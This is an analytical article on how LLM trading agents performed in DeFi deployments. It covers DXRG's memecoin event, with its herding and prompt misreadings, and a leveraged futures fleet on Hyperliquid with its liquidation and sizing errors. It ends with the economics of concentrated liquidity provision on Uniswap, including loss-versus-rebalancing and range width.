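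The team deleted the percentages from the activity slider and described the settings in comparative terms. This restored the intended order, which held in the live event, where agents at the lowest activity setting traded on 2.8 per cent of turns and those at the highest on 16.8 per cent. The trade-size slider also worked. Average purchases were about 2 per cent of available ether at level 1 and about 95 per cent at level 5.

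The final prompt still contains numbers where DXRG wanted a definite rule, such as a wait of about 40 minutes between selling a token and buying it back. The model could misread those numbers too, but the hard limits, including maximum trade size and maximum slippage, applied however it read the prompt.

### Selling a token that was about to pay out

The elimination rule meant that the price chart could mislead an agent. In a test, the price of the DOGPANTS token crashed as its elimination approached. Its holders were due compensation, so keeping the token could be worth more than selling it during the crash. The prompt described the crash first, and the agents concluded that their reason for holding the token had failed. They placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours.

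The team rewrote the section to explain the payout first and then the fall in price, but did not tell agents to hold, because selling could still be the better choice. In the affected test population, the share of capital that agents had invested in tokens later rose from 42.9 to 78.0 per cent, the largest single change in the pre-launch tests.

The agents' model could apply the elimination rule once the prompt stated it clearly. This is some reason to expect that agents can handle unfamiliar financial rules if the developer knows which rules matter and explains them. DXRG had written this rule itself, but an agent in the wider DeFi market will encounter contracts with unusual terms that its developer has never read.

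The test also showed that having many agents provides little protection against a shared error. Each agent misread the same text in the same way, so thousands of orders went in the same direction.

### What 99.9 per cent settlement success leaves out

Barton and colleagues report that 99.9 per cent of "policy-valid submitted transactions" settled during the live event. This figure counts only model answers that could be read as an order and that passed the harness's checks on token, balance, size and slippage. The paper does not include the number of answers that failed these steps in live trading.

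Suppose a model proposes 1,000 trades, the harness rejects 200, and 799 of the other 800 settle. Settlement success is then 99.9 per cent, although only 79.9 per cent of the proposals led to a trade. The rejections may reassure the owner that the hard limits are working, but any account of the model's reliability should include them.

The figure also counts a bad decision as a success if the transaction goes through. A sale based on an invented rule counts towards the 99.9 per cent, as does the sale of a token just before it pays compensation. The follow-up paper notes that the figure comes only from DXRG's internal records. The figure supports a claim about the code that builds and submits transactions, but it does not measure the quality of the trades.

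### Nearly half the vaults buy one token

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. At the peak, agents made 441 purchases in a minute. This was far above the average rate for the whole event, which was about 600 on-chain actions an hour across all tokens, including sales.

Selling also came in waves. In the largest, agents sold a token called POOPCOIN 438 times, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. At that pace the wave would have lasted more than an hour. The harness called each agent about every five minutes, so later sellers had time to see the earlier sales in their data.

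Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 selling cascades, which they defined as at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes. That threshold is low for such a large population. If most of the 300,000 on-chain actions were trades, an average token saw about eight trades every ten minutes while all 12 tokens existed, and the remaining tokens would have seen more after each elimination. Some groups of ten sales would therefore have occurred by chance. Neither paper estimates how many, so the FEET and POOPCOIN episodes are better evidence of herding than the total number of cascades.

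Most trades (92.9 per cent) took place in five-minute periods in which agents both bought and sold the same token. Barton and colleagues attribute this to differences in the owners' settings, strategies and holdings, which could lead copies of one model to make opposite trades. The figure shows that agents rarely all traded in the same direction, but it doesn't show that the two sides were balanced, because a period with 400 purchases and one sale also counts as two-sided.

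The agents' portfolios also became more alike. Of the tokens held by at least one vault in a pair, the average share held by both rose from 0.304 to 0.473. Some of this increase would have happened without herding, because eliminations left fewer tokens to choose from.

### Why tests of single agents could not rule this out

The agents did not message each other, but they all read the same market data, and each purchase of FEET added to the volume and price rise that later agents saw. An agent looking for rising tokens could then buy, making FEET look more attractive to the next one. This process cannot start in a replay of a saved situation, because the agent's purchase changes nothing that other agents read.

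The effect on each agent can be tiny and still matter. Suppose one purchase raises every agent's chance of buying the same token soon afterwards by 0.03 percentage points. Among 2,000 agents, it leads on average to 0.6 further purchases. Each of those leads to another 0.6, so the expected total is

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 purchases.

Among 3,454 agents, each purchase leads to about 1.04 more, so the buying can keep growing until the agents run short of ether or find the price too high. A rehearsal with 2,000 agents could therefore stay calm and the launch could still set off runaway buying, even if the individual agents are unchanged.

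This response would be hard to detect in a replay test. If an agent normally buys in 4 per cent of situations, a tester would need more than three million replays with the extra purchase, and as many without it, to detect an increase of 0.03 percentage points. A tester who suspects herding can instead add 100 purchases to the data. If their effects add together, the agent's buying rate rises by 3 percentage points, which the tester could detect with about 500 replays of each version. This would give useful warning of a rush but not its size, which also depends on how many people join, what strategies they write and how much ether their agents have left.

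DXRG had good reason to expect some kind of herding. In May 2025 it ran a simulation in which 36,651 agents traded with play money, and attention concentrated on a few of the 5,777 tokens the agents created. But the company could not have known from this which token agents would rush into (FEET), when they would do so (1 March) or what share of active vaults would join (45 per cent).

Barton and colleagues do not isolate the cause of the live cascades. The DOGPANTS test suggests that agents with the same model and prompt can reach the same conclusion from the same data without seeing the effect of one another's trades. DXRG could have measured how much seeing that effect added to the cascades by hiding recent volume from a random group of agents and comparing their purchases with those of the rest. But it kept the harness identical for all agents throughout the event, so the record contains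 no such comparison.

### Would different models help?

If agents make independent errors, the errors tend to cancel out as more agents trade. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show what happens when the errors are correlated. They divide an agent's order into a part that responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average over N agents is

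σ² × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 invented market situations and found that adding agents, however many, could reduce the variance only from 0.021 to 0.010. That implies a ρ of about 0.5, so no number of these agents would reduce the variance more than about two independent agents would.

Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. Pairs from the same provider were not significantly more alike than other pairs once capability was taken into account. This evidence is limited, because seven models give only 21 pairs and the pairs overlap, but it suggests that an operator can't count on its agents to make independent decisions just because they use models from different companies. MEMEbench also found similar preferences for certain token names in Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen.

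*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which examines the security of proposed trading systems, cites a consistent result from a prediction market, where ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

Correlated decisions can make prices more or less accurate, depending on the information agents share. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single asset with a known true value. The price followed that value more closely as more agents with accurate information about it joined. But when every agent read the same false commentary that the asset was overvalued, the average pricing error at full participation reached five to seven times the baseline.

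A memecoin has no such true value to pull its price back. The simulated market also had a dealer who always quoted prices with a fixed spread, unlike a Uniswap pool, so the size of the error does not carry over to DeFi. The mechanism still applies, because agents that share a data feed will also share its mistakes.

Even sensible rules can produce a wave of sales if enough owners use them. A stop-loss, for example, is an instruction to sell when a price falls to a set level. If many agents have one, the first sales can push the price down to the level at which the next agents sell. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model trading systems, describes how many stop-losses triggered together can make prices more volatile.

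The hard limits in DX Terminal Pro applied to each trade or each vault. For example, purchases of a newly launched token were limited to 0.01 ether each. This limit rose every five minutes and ended after 50 minutes. It slowed a single large buyer, but 1,000 agents could still spend 10 ether by making one purchase each at the lowest limit. The developers measured herding afterwards and did not use the measurements to control live trading. A limit on the whole fleet's purchases of one token per hour would have restricted the FEET rush whatever its cause, but the harness would have needed a rule for which owners' orders to refuse.

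### What the owners got back

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* reports that 16.2 per cent of the vaults ended in profit and that the median vault returned 0.492 times its stake, so at least half of the vaults lost more than half of their money. The April paper gives no figures for overall performance.

Fees explain only part of this. At 2.3 per cent, the event's trading volume of about 20 million dollars produced about 460,000 dollars in fees. DXRG (2026) reported in its launch announcement that deposits had passed 6.1 million dollars by 27 February, so total fees came to at most about 7.5 per cent of the money deposited. Agents that traded often lost a larger share of their money to fees. An agent that moved its whole stake into a token and back again would have lost half of it to fees after about 15 round trips.

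Buying tokens that had already risen did not help either. In a sample of 4,096 trades from the event, each percentage point the price had moved in the trade's direction over the previous four hours was associated with a return about 3.8 basis points lower. After a 10 per cent rise, the return would be about 0.38 percentage points lower, which is small compared with the fees.

The totals suggest smaller losses than the median does. The follow-up paper reports deposits of 4,984 ether and withdrawals of 4,589, or 92 per cent of deposits. The median and the totals can both be correct if larger vaults lost less, because those vaults count for more in the totals. Owners may also have withdrawn ether that their agents never spent. The April paper describes more than 5,000 ether as "deployed", and neither paper explains why that figure is higher than the one for deposits.

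The April paper reports results for some groups of owners. Among the 87 who used the sliders and written strategies but never the chat function, 41 per cent made a profit. Owners who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who only asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. The follow-up repeats the 4.2 figure but compares the same owners with "the median" instead.

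DXRG did not assign these instructions at random, so owners who write precise exit rules may also know more about trading or watch their vaults more closely. Concrete instructions are also easier to test, whatever their effect on profits. A tester can check whether an agent sold at the stated price, but not whether it tried hard enough to outperform.

The results also come from a market without human traders, so no outsider could buy FEET ahead of the agents or place orders around theirs in a sandwich attack. In an open DeFi pool, other traders could see that thousands of agents react to rising volume, then set off a rush by buying a token.

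## A fleet of agents trading with leverage on Hyperliquid

DXRG's next fleet, DXAP, traded at open-market prices. From June 2026, its agents traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, which matches traders' orders in an order book instead of using a pool. Hyperliquid is the largest decentralised exchange for these contracts, averaging 6.6 billion dollars of trading a day in July 2026, according to *Public Trader Identity* (2026).

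*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* covers the fleet from 8 June to 15 August. Users created 500 to 599 agents, depending on the counting rule, and 91 to 117 were active at a time. As in DX Terminal Pro, owners had five sliders and written strategies, but the agents could now borrow. They completed 231,638 turns, which led to 14,596 fills (executed orders or parts of orders). Most accounts started with 10,000 simulated dollars. The record also includes 5,035 real-money fills from six users, in positions of 14 to 2,000 dollars. DXRG analysed real and simulated trades together, so the results mostly describe simulated trading.

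The fleet had lost 217,000 dollars by 26 July at a fee of 0.055 per cent per trade, and would have lost 148,000 without fees. In the week to 15 August, 15 per cent of active agents made money, compared with 53 per cent of a sample of retail accounts on Hyperliquid. DXRG drew that sample from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders, but the retail accounts also paid real trading costs that the simulator left out.

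### How far the price can fall

The agents used isolated margin, which means that each position has its own deposit and a liquidation leaves the rest of the account untouched. The exchange closes a position when the remaining deposit falls below the maintenance margin, a fixed share of the position's current value. For a purchase with leverage L and a maintenance share m, a price fall of d triggers liquidation when

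1/L − d = m(1 − d), which gives d = (1/L − m)/(1 − m).

DXAP's simulator set m at 0.4 per cent, so at five times leverage the price had to fall by 19.7 per cent.

Leverage also rises as a position loses money. A 5,000-dollar position with a 1,000-dollar deposit has leverage of five. If the position falls by 10 per cent, it is worth 4,500 dollars and the deposit 500, so the leverage rises to nine. *Margining*, Hyperliquid's guide to deposits, explains that the exchange checks leverage only when a trader opens a position and leaves the trader to monitor it afterwards.

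The likelihood of a 19.7 per cent fall depends on the token. DXRG measured each token's volatility at the time of purchase or sale as the standard deviation of its last 24 hourly returns, and sorted the 6,400 positions that closed between 8 June and 24 July into six equal bands. If hourly returns are independent and volatility stays constant, the daily standard deviation is the hourly one times √24. That gives 1.5 per cent in the least volatile band, where liquidation is 13 daily standard deviations away, and 8.6 per cent in the most volatile band, where it is only 2.3 away.

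The table's second column shows the result of this calculation for a purchase at five times leverage in each band. The other figures come from DXRG.

| Hourly volatility, basis points | Distance to liquidation, daily standard deviations | Median position, dollars | Liquidation rate, per cent | Median return, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.8 | 13.0 | 3,500 | 0.7 | −10.6 |
| 49.2 | 8.2 | 4,000 | 2.2 | −34.3 |
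| 70.3 | 5.7 | 5,000 | 4.6 | −44.5 |
| 93.9 | 4.3 | 5,140 | 3.9 | −49.0 |
| 121.8 | 3.3 | 5,405 | 3.6 | −54.9 |
| 175.2 | 2.3 | 5,000 | 4.3 | −98.2 |

### The same leverage in every market

Median leverage was 5x in all six volatility bands, and the rank correlation between volatility and leverage was −0.001. The agents took somewhat larger positions in the more volatile tokens. Liquidations were six times as common in the most volatile band as in the least volatile. Even excluding liquidated positions, the median return fell from −8.5 basis points in the least volatile band to −53.6 in the most volatile.

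The distance to liquidation explains only part of this pattern. The liquidation rate peaked in the third band and then levelled off, although the distance kept shrinking. The calmest band had about seven liquidations, even though a move of 13 standard deviations should practically never happen.

*Dynamic Collateral Control for Permissionless Spot Perpetual Basis Trading* (Krestenko, Butov and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that a price touches the liquidation level within a set time. If the price has no trend, this is twice the chance that it ends the period beyond that level. For a position at five times leverage in the most volatile band, this chance is roughly 1 to 2 per cent a day, but most positions lasted less than a day. In mid-August, the median holding time was about two hours.

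Crypto prices make large jumps more often than this model allows, and a calm token can turn volatile after the purchase. Some positions also have much higher leverage than the median. At 20 times leverage, a fall of 4.6 per cent is enough to cause liquidation, and that is only three daily standard deviations in the calmest band. DXRG reports only the median for each band, so its figures don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

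A volatility-based rule would have reduced leverage in the more volatile bands. In the most volatile band, an agent would have had to use about two times leverage to keep liquidation 5.7 standard deviations away, as it was in the third band. Krestenko and colleagues calculate the leverage that keeps the chance of liquidation within a day at 0.1 per cent on Hyperliquid, after raising recent volatility by half as a precaution. Their limit is 6.9 times for bitcoin, 4.7 for ether and 3.5 for Dogecoin, so five times leverage is within the limit for bitcoin and well above it for Dogecoin. These limits assume a short position, which loses money when the price rises, and would differ a little for a purchase.

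*Agentic Trading* also describes the Kelly criterion, which sets the size of a bet by its expected profit and uncertainty. Since the fleet had no measurable ability to predict prices, the criterion would have set its bets at zero.

### Making agents state their liquidation distance

DXRG tried to correct the sizing with a prompt that required the model to calculate and state its liquidation distance before opening a position. Agents did so in 45.0 per cent of the turns in which they opened one. According to DXRG, they still chose the same sizes, and 5.8 per cent of the positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2 per cent of the others.

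This doesn't show that stating the distance caused liquidations. DXRG did not assign the statements at random, and an agent about to take a large risk may have more reason to state the distance. DXRG reads the statement as a sign of aggressive intent. But if the sizes really were the same, something else must explain the nearly fivefold difference in liquidations, such as the choice of tokens, the holding time or the lack of a stop-loss. To measure the effect of the requirement, DXRG would have to impose it on a random half of the agents and compare the leverage of the two halves, including the agents that ignored it.

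The result suggests that a model can write down a risk and then take it. It does not establish DXRG's broader conclusion that no amount of arithmetic in the prompt can correct a setting fixed elsewhere. Other text did affect leverage in the same fleet. When owners specified a leverage level in their written strategy, the agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.836. An instruction such as "use at most 2x leverage when hourly volatility exceeds 1 per cent" might therefore have worked better than a request for a calculation, though DXRG does not report testing one.

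Feedback from a control outside the model may also help. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) compared five models on 52 weekly decisions from past data, with code that reduced or blocked risky orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded most strongly to these interventions. Across 28 of them, its average intended exposure fell from 1.28 to 0.80 in the next decision, but the code still had to reduce or block 61 per cent of those next decisions.

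### Most liquidations in one configuration

Of the 205 liquidations, 128 (62 per cent) came from agents that used a momentum strategy, which buys assets that have been rising in price, and had the trading-frequency slider at its highest level. This combination accounted for only about 11 per cent of positions. Roughly 18 per cent of those positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4 per cent of all other positions. The 205 liquidations accounted for 74 per cent of the fleet's gross losses.

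The 128 liquidations involved positions from a group of 70 agents, so one reckless owner could not have caused them all. But owners chose the settings, and those who wanted fast momentum trading may also have asked for high leverage. So lowering the leverage setting would not necessarily have made the same owners' agents safer.

Momentum agents with the slider at a lower level closed 411 positions without a liquidation. A developer who had tested only those settings would have concluded from the 3/n formula that the liquidation rate was below 0.7 per cent. Eight types of strategy and five frequency levels make 40 combinations, and an average over all of them can hide a dangerous one. Testing each combination would probably have quickly found the one with an 18 per cent liquidation rate, because 20 independent positions at that rate, spread over many days, have a 98 per cent chance of including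 at least one liquidation.

In DXAP, a written strategy that called for frequent trading often overrode the frequency slider, whereas in DX Terminal Pro the sliders generally prevailed over written strategies. Deleting a strategy did not always stop an agent from following it. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later.

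### Tokens chosen from the screen

The agents could trade about 100 contracts, but the harness highlighted nine of them in a list of the three largest gainers, the three largest losers and the three with the highest trading volume. These nine accounted for 46.5 per cent of new positions, compared with the 8.9 per cent expected if the agents had chosen at random.

Tokens with large price moves attract momentum traders whether or not they appear on a list. DXRG therefore compared the third-largest gainer, which appeared on the list, with the fourth, which did not. The two are nearly identical as investments, but agents opened 290 positions in the third and 160 in the fourth. After adjusting for the general decline in interest from one rank to the next, DXRG estimates that appearing on the list made a token 1.75 times as likely to be chosen, with an uncertainty range of 1.49 to 2.06.

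This is better evidence of cause and effect than the other findings about the fleet, because the developer chose the cut-off at three, and that choice had nothing to do with the tokens. It also means that a change to the display needs new tests, just as an edit to the prompt does.

### Stops outside the model

DXRG compared the agents' own exits with a fixed rule that sells after a 2 per cent loss or a 4 per cent gain. The rule improved the result by 39 basis points per position, and about 60 per cent of that improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation. Neither this rule nor any of the other 15 exit rules DXRG tried made the fleet profitable. If the comparison assumes, as the simulator does, that orders fill without slippage, it overstates how much a stop-loss can save when prices fall fast.

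Wider stops worsened results by an average of 69 basis points in the most volatile quarter of positions. A smaller position with the same stop would at least have lost less.

In one 48-hour period, the live version of this control left 24 of 35 new positions without a protective order, because the agents had reached a quota on such orders and the harness did not retry. DXRG now proposes combining the purchase and its stop in a single operation, so that neither can take effect without the other.

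In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller fleet with similar strengths and weaknesses. Their company, Hygentra AI, ran four agents on Hyperliquid prices from February to August 2026. The agents closed 2,627 positions, 483 of them with real orders. Code outside the model carried out the stops, and 97.5 per cent of losses stayed within them.

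Three of the four agents used the same median stop in calm and volatile markets. Naja and colleagues count this as discipline, since no agent loosened its limits under pressure, whereas DXRG counts its own agents' constant leverage as their largest defect. Both descriptions fit, because an agent can consistently follow a rule that doesn't suit every market. For example, a calm token rarely moves enough to trigger a 1 per cent stop, but a volatile one can do so in an ordinary hour.

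A configuration flag also switched off the Hygentra fleet's stops from 13 to 25 August, while the company moved its infrastructure. Bitcoin rose by more than 7 per cent on two days in that period, and some of the fleet's orders by then used real money. Testing the stops in July would not have revealed this problem, because they were still working then.

### Would a stronger model have avoided these errors?

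DXRG saved 416 situations from seven days of live operation and gave them to Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen 3.7. It scored each choice by regret, which is how far the choice's result fell short of the best available in that situation. The models' average regret ranged from 263.3 to 264.4 basis points, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. When DXRG removed the option of doing nothing, the models' choices of token and direction were no better than chance.

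The models differed in consistency. DXRG repeated 280 decisions three times each, and Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of token or direction in 35 per cent of them, compared with 90 to 95 per cent for the Qwen models. A more consistent agent is easier to test, but the more consistent models did not make more profitable choices here. The full replay cost 204 dollars with Claude Fable 5 and 8 dollars with Qwen 3.7 Plus.

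These results suggest that a stronger model would not have picked better trades over such short periods, but they are little help in understanding the sizing errors. The consistency test recorded the token and direction of a trade, and the regret score capped extreme values, so a few disastrous results such as liquidations would hardly have affected it. The live record can't establish whether a stronger model would make fewer sizing errors either, because 86 of the 91 agents active on 22 July used the same model, Qwen 3.7 Plus.

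A stronger model could not have repaired the missing protective orders or had access to tokens that the harness did not show, but it might have responded to the volatility. DXRG could test this with the same saved situations by tripling the volatility in the prompt, changing nothing else, and recording the leverage each model chooses. At the prices above, the test would cost less than one liquidated deposit of 1,000 dollars, and a developer could run it before launch.

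Profit is a poor measure for such comparisons. DXRG found that when two identical agents ran on schedules 15 minutes apart, one could lose 88 dollars while the other gained 21. In Alpha Arena, a 2025 competition, six models each traded 10,000 real dollars on Hyperliquid. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen 3 MAX took the lead at the very end, but with only one account per model, the results can't show whether that was skill.

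### What the simulator left out

DXAP's simulator filled every order at the current price, however large, and left out funding payments. Its agents still wrote about funding income they never received. The missing payments were probably small for most positions. Krestenko and colleagues put average funding on Hyperliquid at about 0.6 to 2.7 basis points a day for four large tokens, so a two-hour position would have paid or received a fraction of a basis point. The missing slippage is harder to judge because it varies with each order. The fleet also could not have reproduced the herding seen in DX Terminal Pro, because simulated orders don't move prices.

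The simulator liquidated positions too late because it set the maintenance margin at only 0.4 per cent. Hyperliquid's published rules, *Liquidations*, set it between 1.25 and 16.7 per cent, depending on the token. For Dogecoin it is 5 per cent, so a purchase at five times leverage faces liquidation after the price falls 15.8 per cent, compared with 19.7 per cent in the simulator. DXRG estimates that its simulator liquidated positions about twice as late as the exchange would. The price move needed to trigger liquidation was close to twice as large only for positions near a token's maximum leverage.

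Real liquidation rates would therefore have been higher, because Hyperliquid would have liquidated some positions that survived in the simulation. The loss from each liquidation might have been smaller, because Hyperliquid first tries to sell the position in the order book and returns whatever remains of the deposit. In the Dogecoin example, about 210 dollars of a 1,000-dollar deposit would remain if the position sold at the liquidation price. But if the deposit falls below two-thirds of the maintenance margin before the sale succeeds, a backstop fund takes over the position and the trader gets nothing back.

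A developer can correct the margin rule and funding payments before deployment because the exchange publishes the formulas. The simulator in *M3FT* (2026), a study of agents trading perpetual futures, already accounts for fees, funding, margin and liquidation. But no published formula gives the price a forced sale will get during a crash.

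## Managing a liquidity position on an automated market maker

The agents described so far decide when to buy and sell. An agent can also act as a liquidity provider, collecting fees while the pool buys and sells on its behalf. It mainly decides which price range to serve and when to move it. A poor choice can lose money steadily even if no individual trade looks wrong.

### Impermanent loss

Suppose one provider owns the whole pool of 100 ether and 200,000 dollar tokens from the earlier example and charges no fees. Under the constant-product rule, the product of the two reserves must stay at 20 million. If ether rises from 2,000 to 2,800 dollars on the large exchanges, the pool's price is still 2,000 dollars. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, then buy ether from the pool until its price also reaches 2,800 dollars.

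The pool then holds 84.5 ether and 236,643 dollars, worth 473,286 dollars together. The original assets would have been worth 480,000 dollars in a wallet. The 6,714-dollar shortfall compared with holding the assets is called impermanent loss because it disappears if ether falls back to 2,000 dollars and arbitrageurs reverse their trades.

*Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) uses an example with the same proportions to show that this comparison hides a cost. The pool sold 15.5 ether as the price rose and bought it back as the price fell, both at an average of 2,366 dollars, and ended with 400,000 dollars. Someone who sold that amount on an exchange at 2,800 dollars and bought it back at 2,000 would have ended with 412,388 dollars.

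The difference of 12,388 dollars is the loss-versus-rebalancing. It compares the pool with a portfolio that always holds as much ether as the pool but trades at the market price. Unlike impermanent loss, which depends on the starting date and can return to zero, loss-versus-rebalancing can only grow, and fees have to make up for it.

### The loss rate and what it means for testing

When the outside price moves, the pool trades at an average price about halfway between the old price and the new one. It therefore loses half the price change on each unit it trades. A larger price change also makes it trade more units, so the loss grows with the square of the change. For a constant-product pool, Milionis and colleagues derive

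daily loss ÷ value of the position = σ²/8,

where σ is the standard deviation of daily returns. At a volatility of 5 per cent a day, the loss is 3.1 basis points a day, or about 11 per cent a year. Doubling the volatility quadruples it. The formula assumes that arbitrageurs act immediately and pay no fees. Real arbitrageurs do pay fees, which tends to reduce their profits.

Milionis and colleagues also measured the returns of a large ether–dollar pool on Uniswap version 2 from August 2021 to July 2022. The average return was −6.2 per cent a year. After they subtracted the gains and losses from owning the pool's ether, the return was about 9 per cent a year, because fees exceeded the loss to arbitrageurs. Changes in the price of ether accounted for 99.991 per cent of the variance in the pool's returns.

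An owner who judges a liquidity agent by its raw profit is therefore mostly measuring changes in the price of ether. With the ether exposure subtracted every minute, the pool's annual Sharpe ratio was 23, which implies a t-statistic of about 6.5 after four weeks, compared with 0.3 for an excellent trading strategy. So four weeks of data can show whether a liquidity position earned more in fees than it lost to arbitrage, but not whether it will do so next month. The calculation ignores the cost of hedging, and a position in a narrow range would give noisier results.

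### Narrowing the range

In a Uniswap version 2 pool, the deposit covers every possible price, so most of it is never used. Version 3 introduced concentrated liquidity, which lets providers choose a lower and an upper price. The position earns fees only while the pool's price is between them, but each dollar supports more trading within that range.

Suppose the price is P and the range runs from P/k to Pk. From the formulas of Milionis and colleagues, a position with liquidity L is worth

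2L√P × (1 − 1/√k),

while a full-range position with the same liquidity is worth 2L√P. Both lose the same number of dollars to arbitrageurs. The narrow position does so with less capital, so its loss per dollar is higher:

daily loss ÷ value = σ²/8 × 1/(1 − 1/√k).

With k = 1.1, the multiplier is about 21.5 and the loss is 67 basis points a day. The table gives other ranges around a price of 2,000 dollars, again at 5 per cent daily volatility. The last two columns assume that the price has no trend, so it leaves the range after (ln k)²/σ² days on average, and that the agent recentres the range each time at a cost of 15 basis points.

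| Range, dollars | Multiplier | Loss at the centre, basis points a day | Average time in range | Recentring cost, basis points a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prices | 1 | 3.1 | no limit | 0 |
| 1,000–4,000 | 3.4 | 10.7 | 192 days | 0.1 |
| 1,333–3,000 | 5.4 | 17 | 66 days | 0.2 |
| 1,818–2,200 | 21.5 | 67 | 3.6 days | 4.1 |
| 1,905–2,100 | 41.5 | 130 | 23 hours | 16 |
| 1,980–2,020 | 201 | 630 | 57 minutes | 379 |

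As long as the position is small compared with the pool, its fees rise by the same multiplier. If a full-range position earns 2 basis points a day and loses 3.1, the range with k = 1.1 earns 43 and loses 67. An agent therefore can't make an unprofitable pool profitable by narrowing its range, and needs a pool and a period in which fees already exceed the loss. To cover a loss of 67 basis points a day, the position needs daily trades worth 2.2 times its value in a pool that charges 0.3 per cent, or 13 times its value in one that charges 0.05 per cent.

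In many pools, fees have not covered liquidity providers' losses. *Not All LPs Are Equal* (Sadeghi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the price of each trade in selected Uniswap pools with the market price 15 seconds later, from February to November 2025. In the version 3 pool for ether and USDC (a dollar token) with a 0.05 per cent fee on Ethereum, providers lost 5.4 million dollars after fees, or 1.15 basis points of trading volume. Passive providers did better on average in pools with higher fees. These figures exclude gas, the fee for sending a transaction, and relate profit to trading volume rather than deposited capital.

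### What it costs to move a position

Suppose an agent puts 10,000 dollars into the range from 1,818 to 2,200 dollars, half of it as ether. If ether falls to 1,818 dollars, the pool will have converted all of the agent's dollars into ether. The position is then worth 9,313 dollars before fees, compared with 9,545 dollars for holding the original assets. It now earns no fees, and its value rises or falls with the price of ether.

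To start earning again, the agent can withdraw its assets, collect the fees and reinvest everything in a new range. *SAiFE-gym* (2026), a set of simulation environments for liquidity agents, models these steps. A position centred on the new price needs about half its value in dollars, so the agent must sell half its ether before reinvesting. At a swap fee of 0.3 per cent, the sale costs 0.15 per cent of the whole position, plus slippage and gas.

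Recentring also changes how much the position gains or loses from later price moves. If ether returns to 2,000 dollars, the recentred position is worth 9,540 dollars, while the old one would have recovered to 10,000. If ether instead falls to 1,653 dollars, the recentred position is worth 8,673 dollars and the old one 8,466. An agent that recentres after every move is therefore choosing how much ether to own as well as maintaining its position.

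The best width balances the extra fees against the cost of recentring. Let m be the daily amount by which fees exceed the loss on a full-range position, c the cost of recentring once, and h the logarithm of k. For narrow ranges, the daily profit is roughly

2m/h − cσ²/h²,

which is highest when h = cσ²/m. If m is 1 basis point and c is 15, the best range extends a little under 4 per cent on either side of the price and earns about 27 basis points a day. But if the true m is only half a basis point, the same range earns almost nothing. This holds for any values in the formula, because a developer who picks the best width from an estimate of m loses the entire profit if the estimate is twice the true value.

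Gas makes narrow ranges especially expensive for small accounts. A $2 gas fee is 20 basis points of a $1,000 position but 0.2 basis points of a $100,000 one.

### A learned agent in simulation

Chionas, Kleitsikas and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Liquidity Provision*, used reinforcement learning to train agents to manage a 1,000-dollar position in a simulated pool with a 0.3 per cent fee. At a limited number of decision points, an agent could keep its range or pay for gas to move it. Its inputs were the gap between the pool's price and the outside price, its holdings, the fees earned so far and the cost of gas. One type of agent chose both ends of the range, while another used a range of fixed, narrow width and chose only where to place it.

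They trained separate agents for 72 combinations of volatility, gas cost and attitude to risk, and tested them on 1,000 new simulated runs. Training penalised the risk-averse agents when their holdings of the risky asset moved away from a target. The table shows the average profit in dollars, followed by the average profit in the worst 5 per cent of runs.

| Strategy | Low volatility, gas 2 | Medium volatility, gas 4 | High volatility, gas 6 |
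|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, narrow range | 49.9 / 9.2 | 6.5 / −35.7 | −0.1 / −52.7 |
| Learned, narrow range, risk-averse | 46.1 / 9.3 | 2.3 / −8.9 | 0.0 / −0.2 |
| Recentre after a set number of trades | 49.7 / 6.9 | 5.7 / −36.2 | −5.4 / −62.6 |
| Narrow range, never moved | 15.9 / −14.5 | 6.5 / −35.4 | 0.1 / −56.2 |

In the calm market, the learned agent earned no more than a simple rule that Chionas and colleagues had tuned for each scenario, although the agent's worst runs were better than the rule's. In the medium market, the agent did no better than a position that never moved. An analytical strategy from earlier research averaged 15 dollars in that market, but Chionas and colleagues let it move its range without paying for gas.

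The risk-averse agent's advantage in the most volatile market came mostly from not depositing at all. This was sensible, but an agent rewarded only for fees would have no reason to do it. Each agent also faced the same volatility and gas costs in the test as in training, so the results don't show whether an agent trained in a calm market would withdraw when volatility tripled. A developer with this simulator could find out by testing the calm-market agents in the volatile market.

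Other researchers use records from real pools. *Adaptive Dueling Double Deep Q-networks in Uniswap V3 Replication and Extension* (2025) describes an earlier agent built on data from two ether pools. The agent's developers reported that it beat every baseline on fees, gas, loss-versus-rebalancing and profit. *Toxicity-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Liquidity Provisioning on Uniswap v3* (2026), a preprint, adds signals of trading by better-informed people to what the agent observes.

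### What a liquidity backtest must assume

To backtest a trading agent, a tester has to work out what price the agent would have paid. For an agent that manages liquidity, the tester also has to work out who would have traded with it, and historical records don't include those trades because the agent's position didn't exist.

The simulation by Chionas and colleagues assumes that each trade moves the price by one fixed step, however much liquidity the pool holds. If the agent adds liquidity, moving the price takes a larger trade, so in the simulation the agent's deposit increases trading volume and fees. This is realistic for arbitrageurs, who keep trading until the pool's price matches the market. But a person who wants to sell one ether will not sell two just because the pool is deeper. Chionas and colleagues state that their results on fees and losses assume a provider that is small relative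 to the pool.

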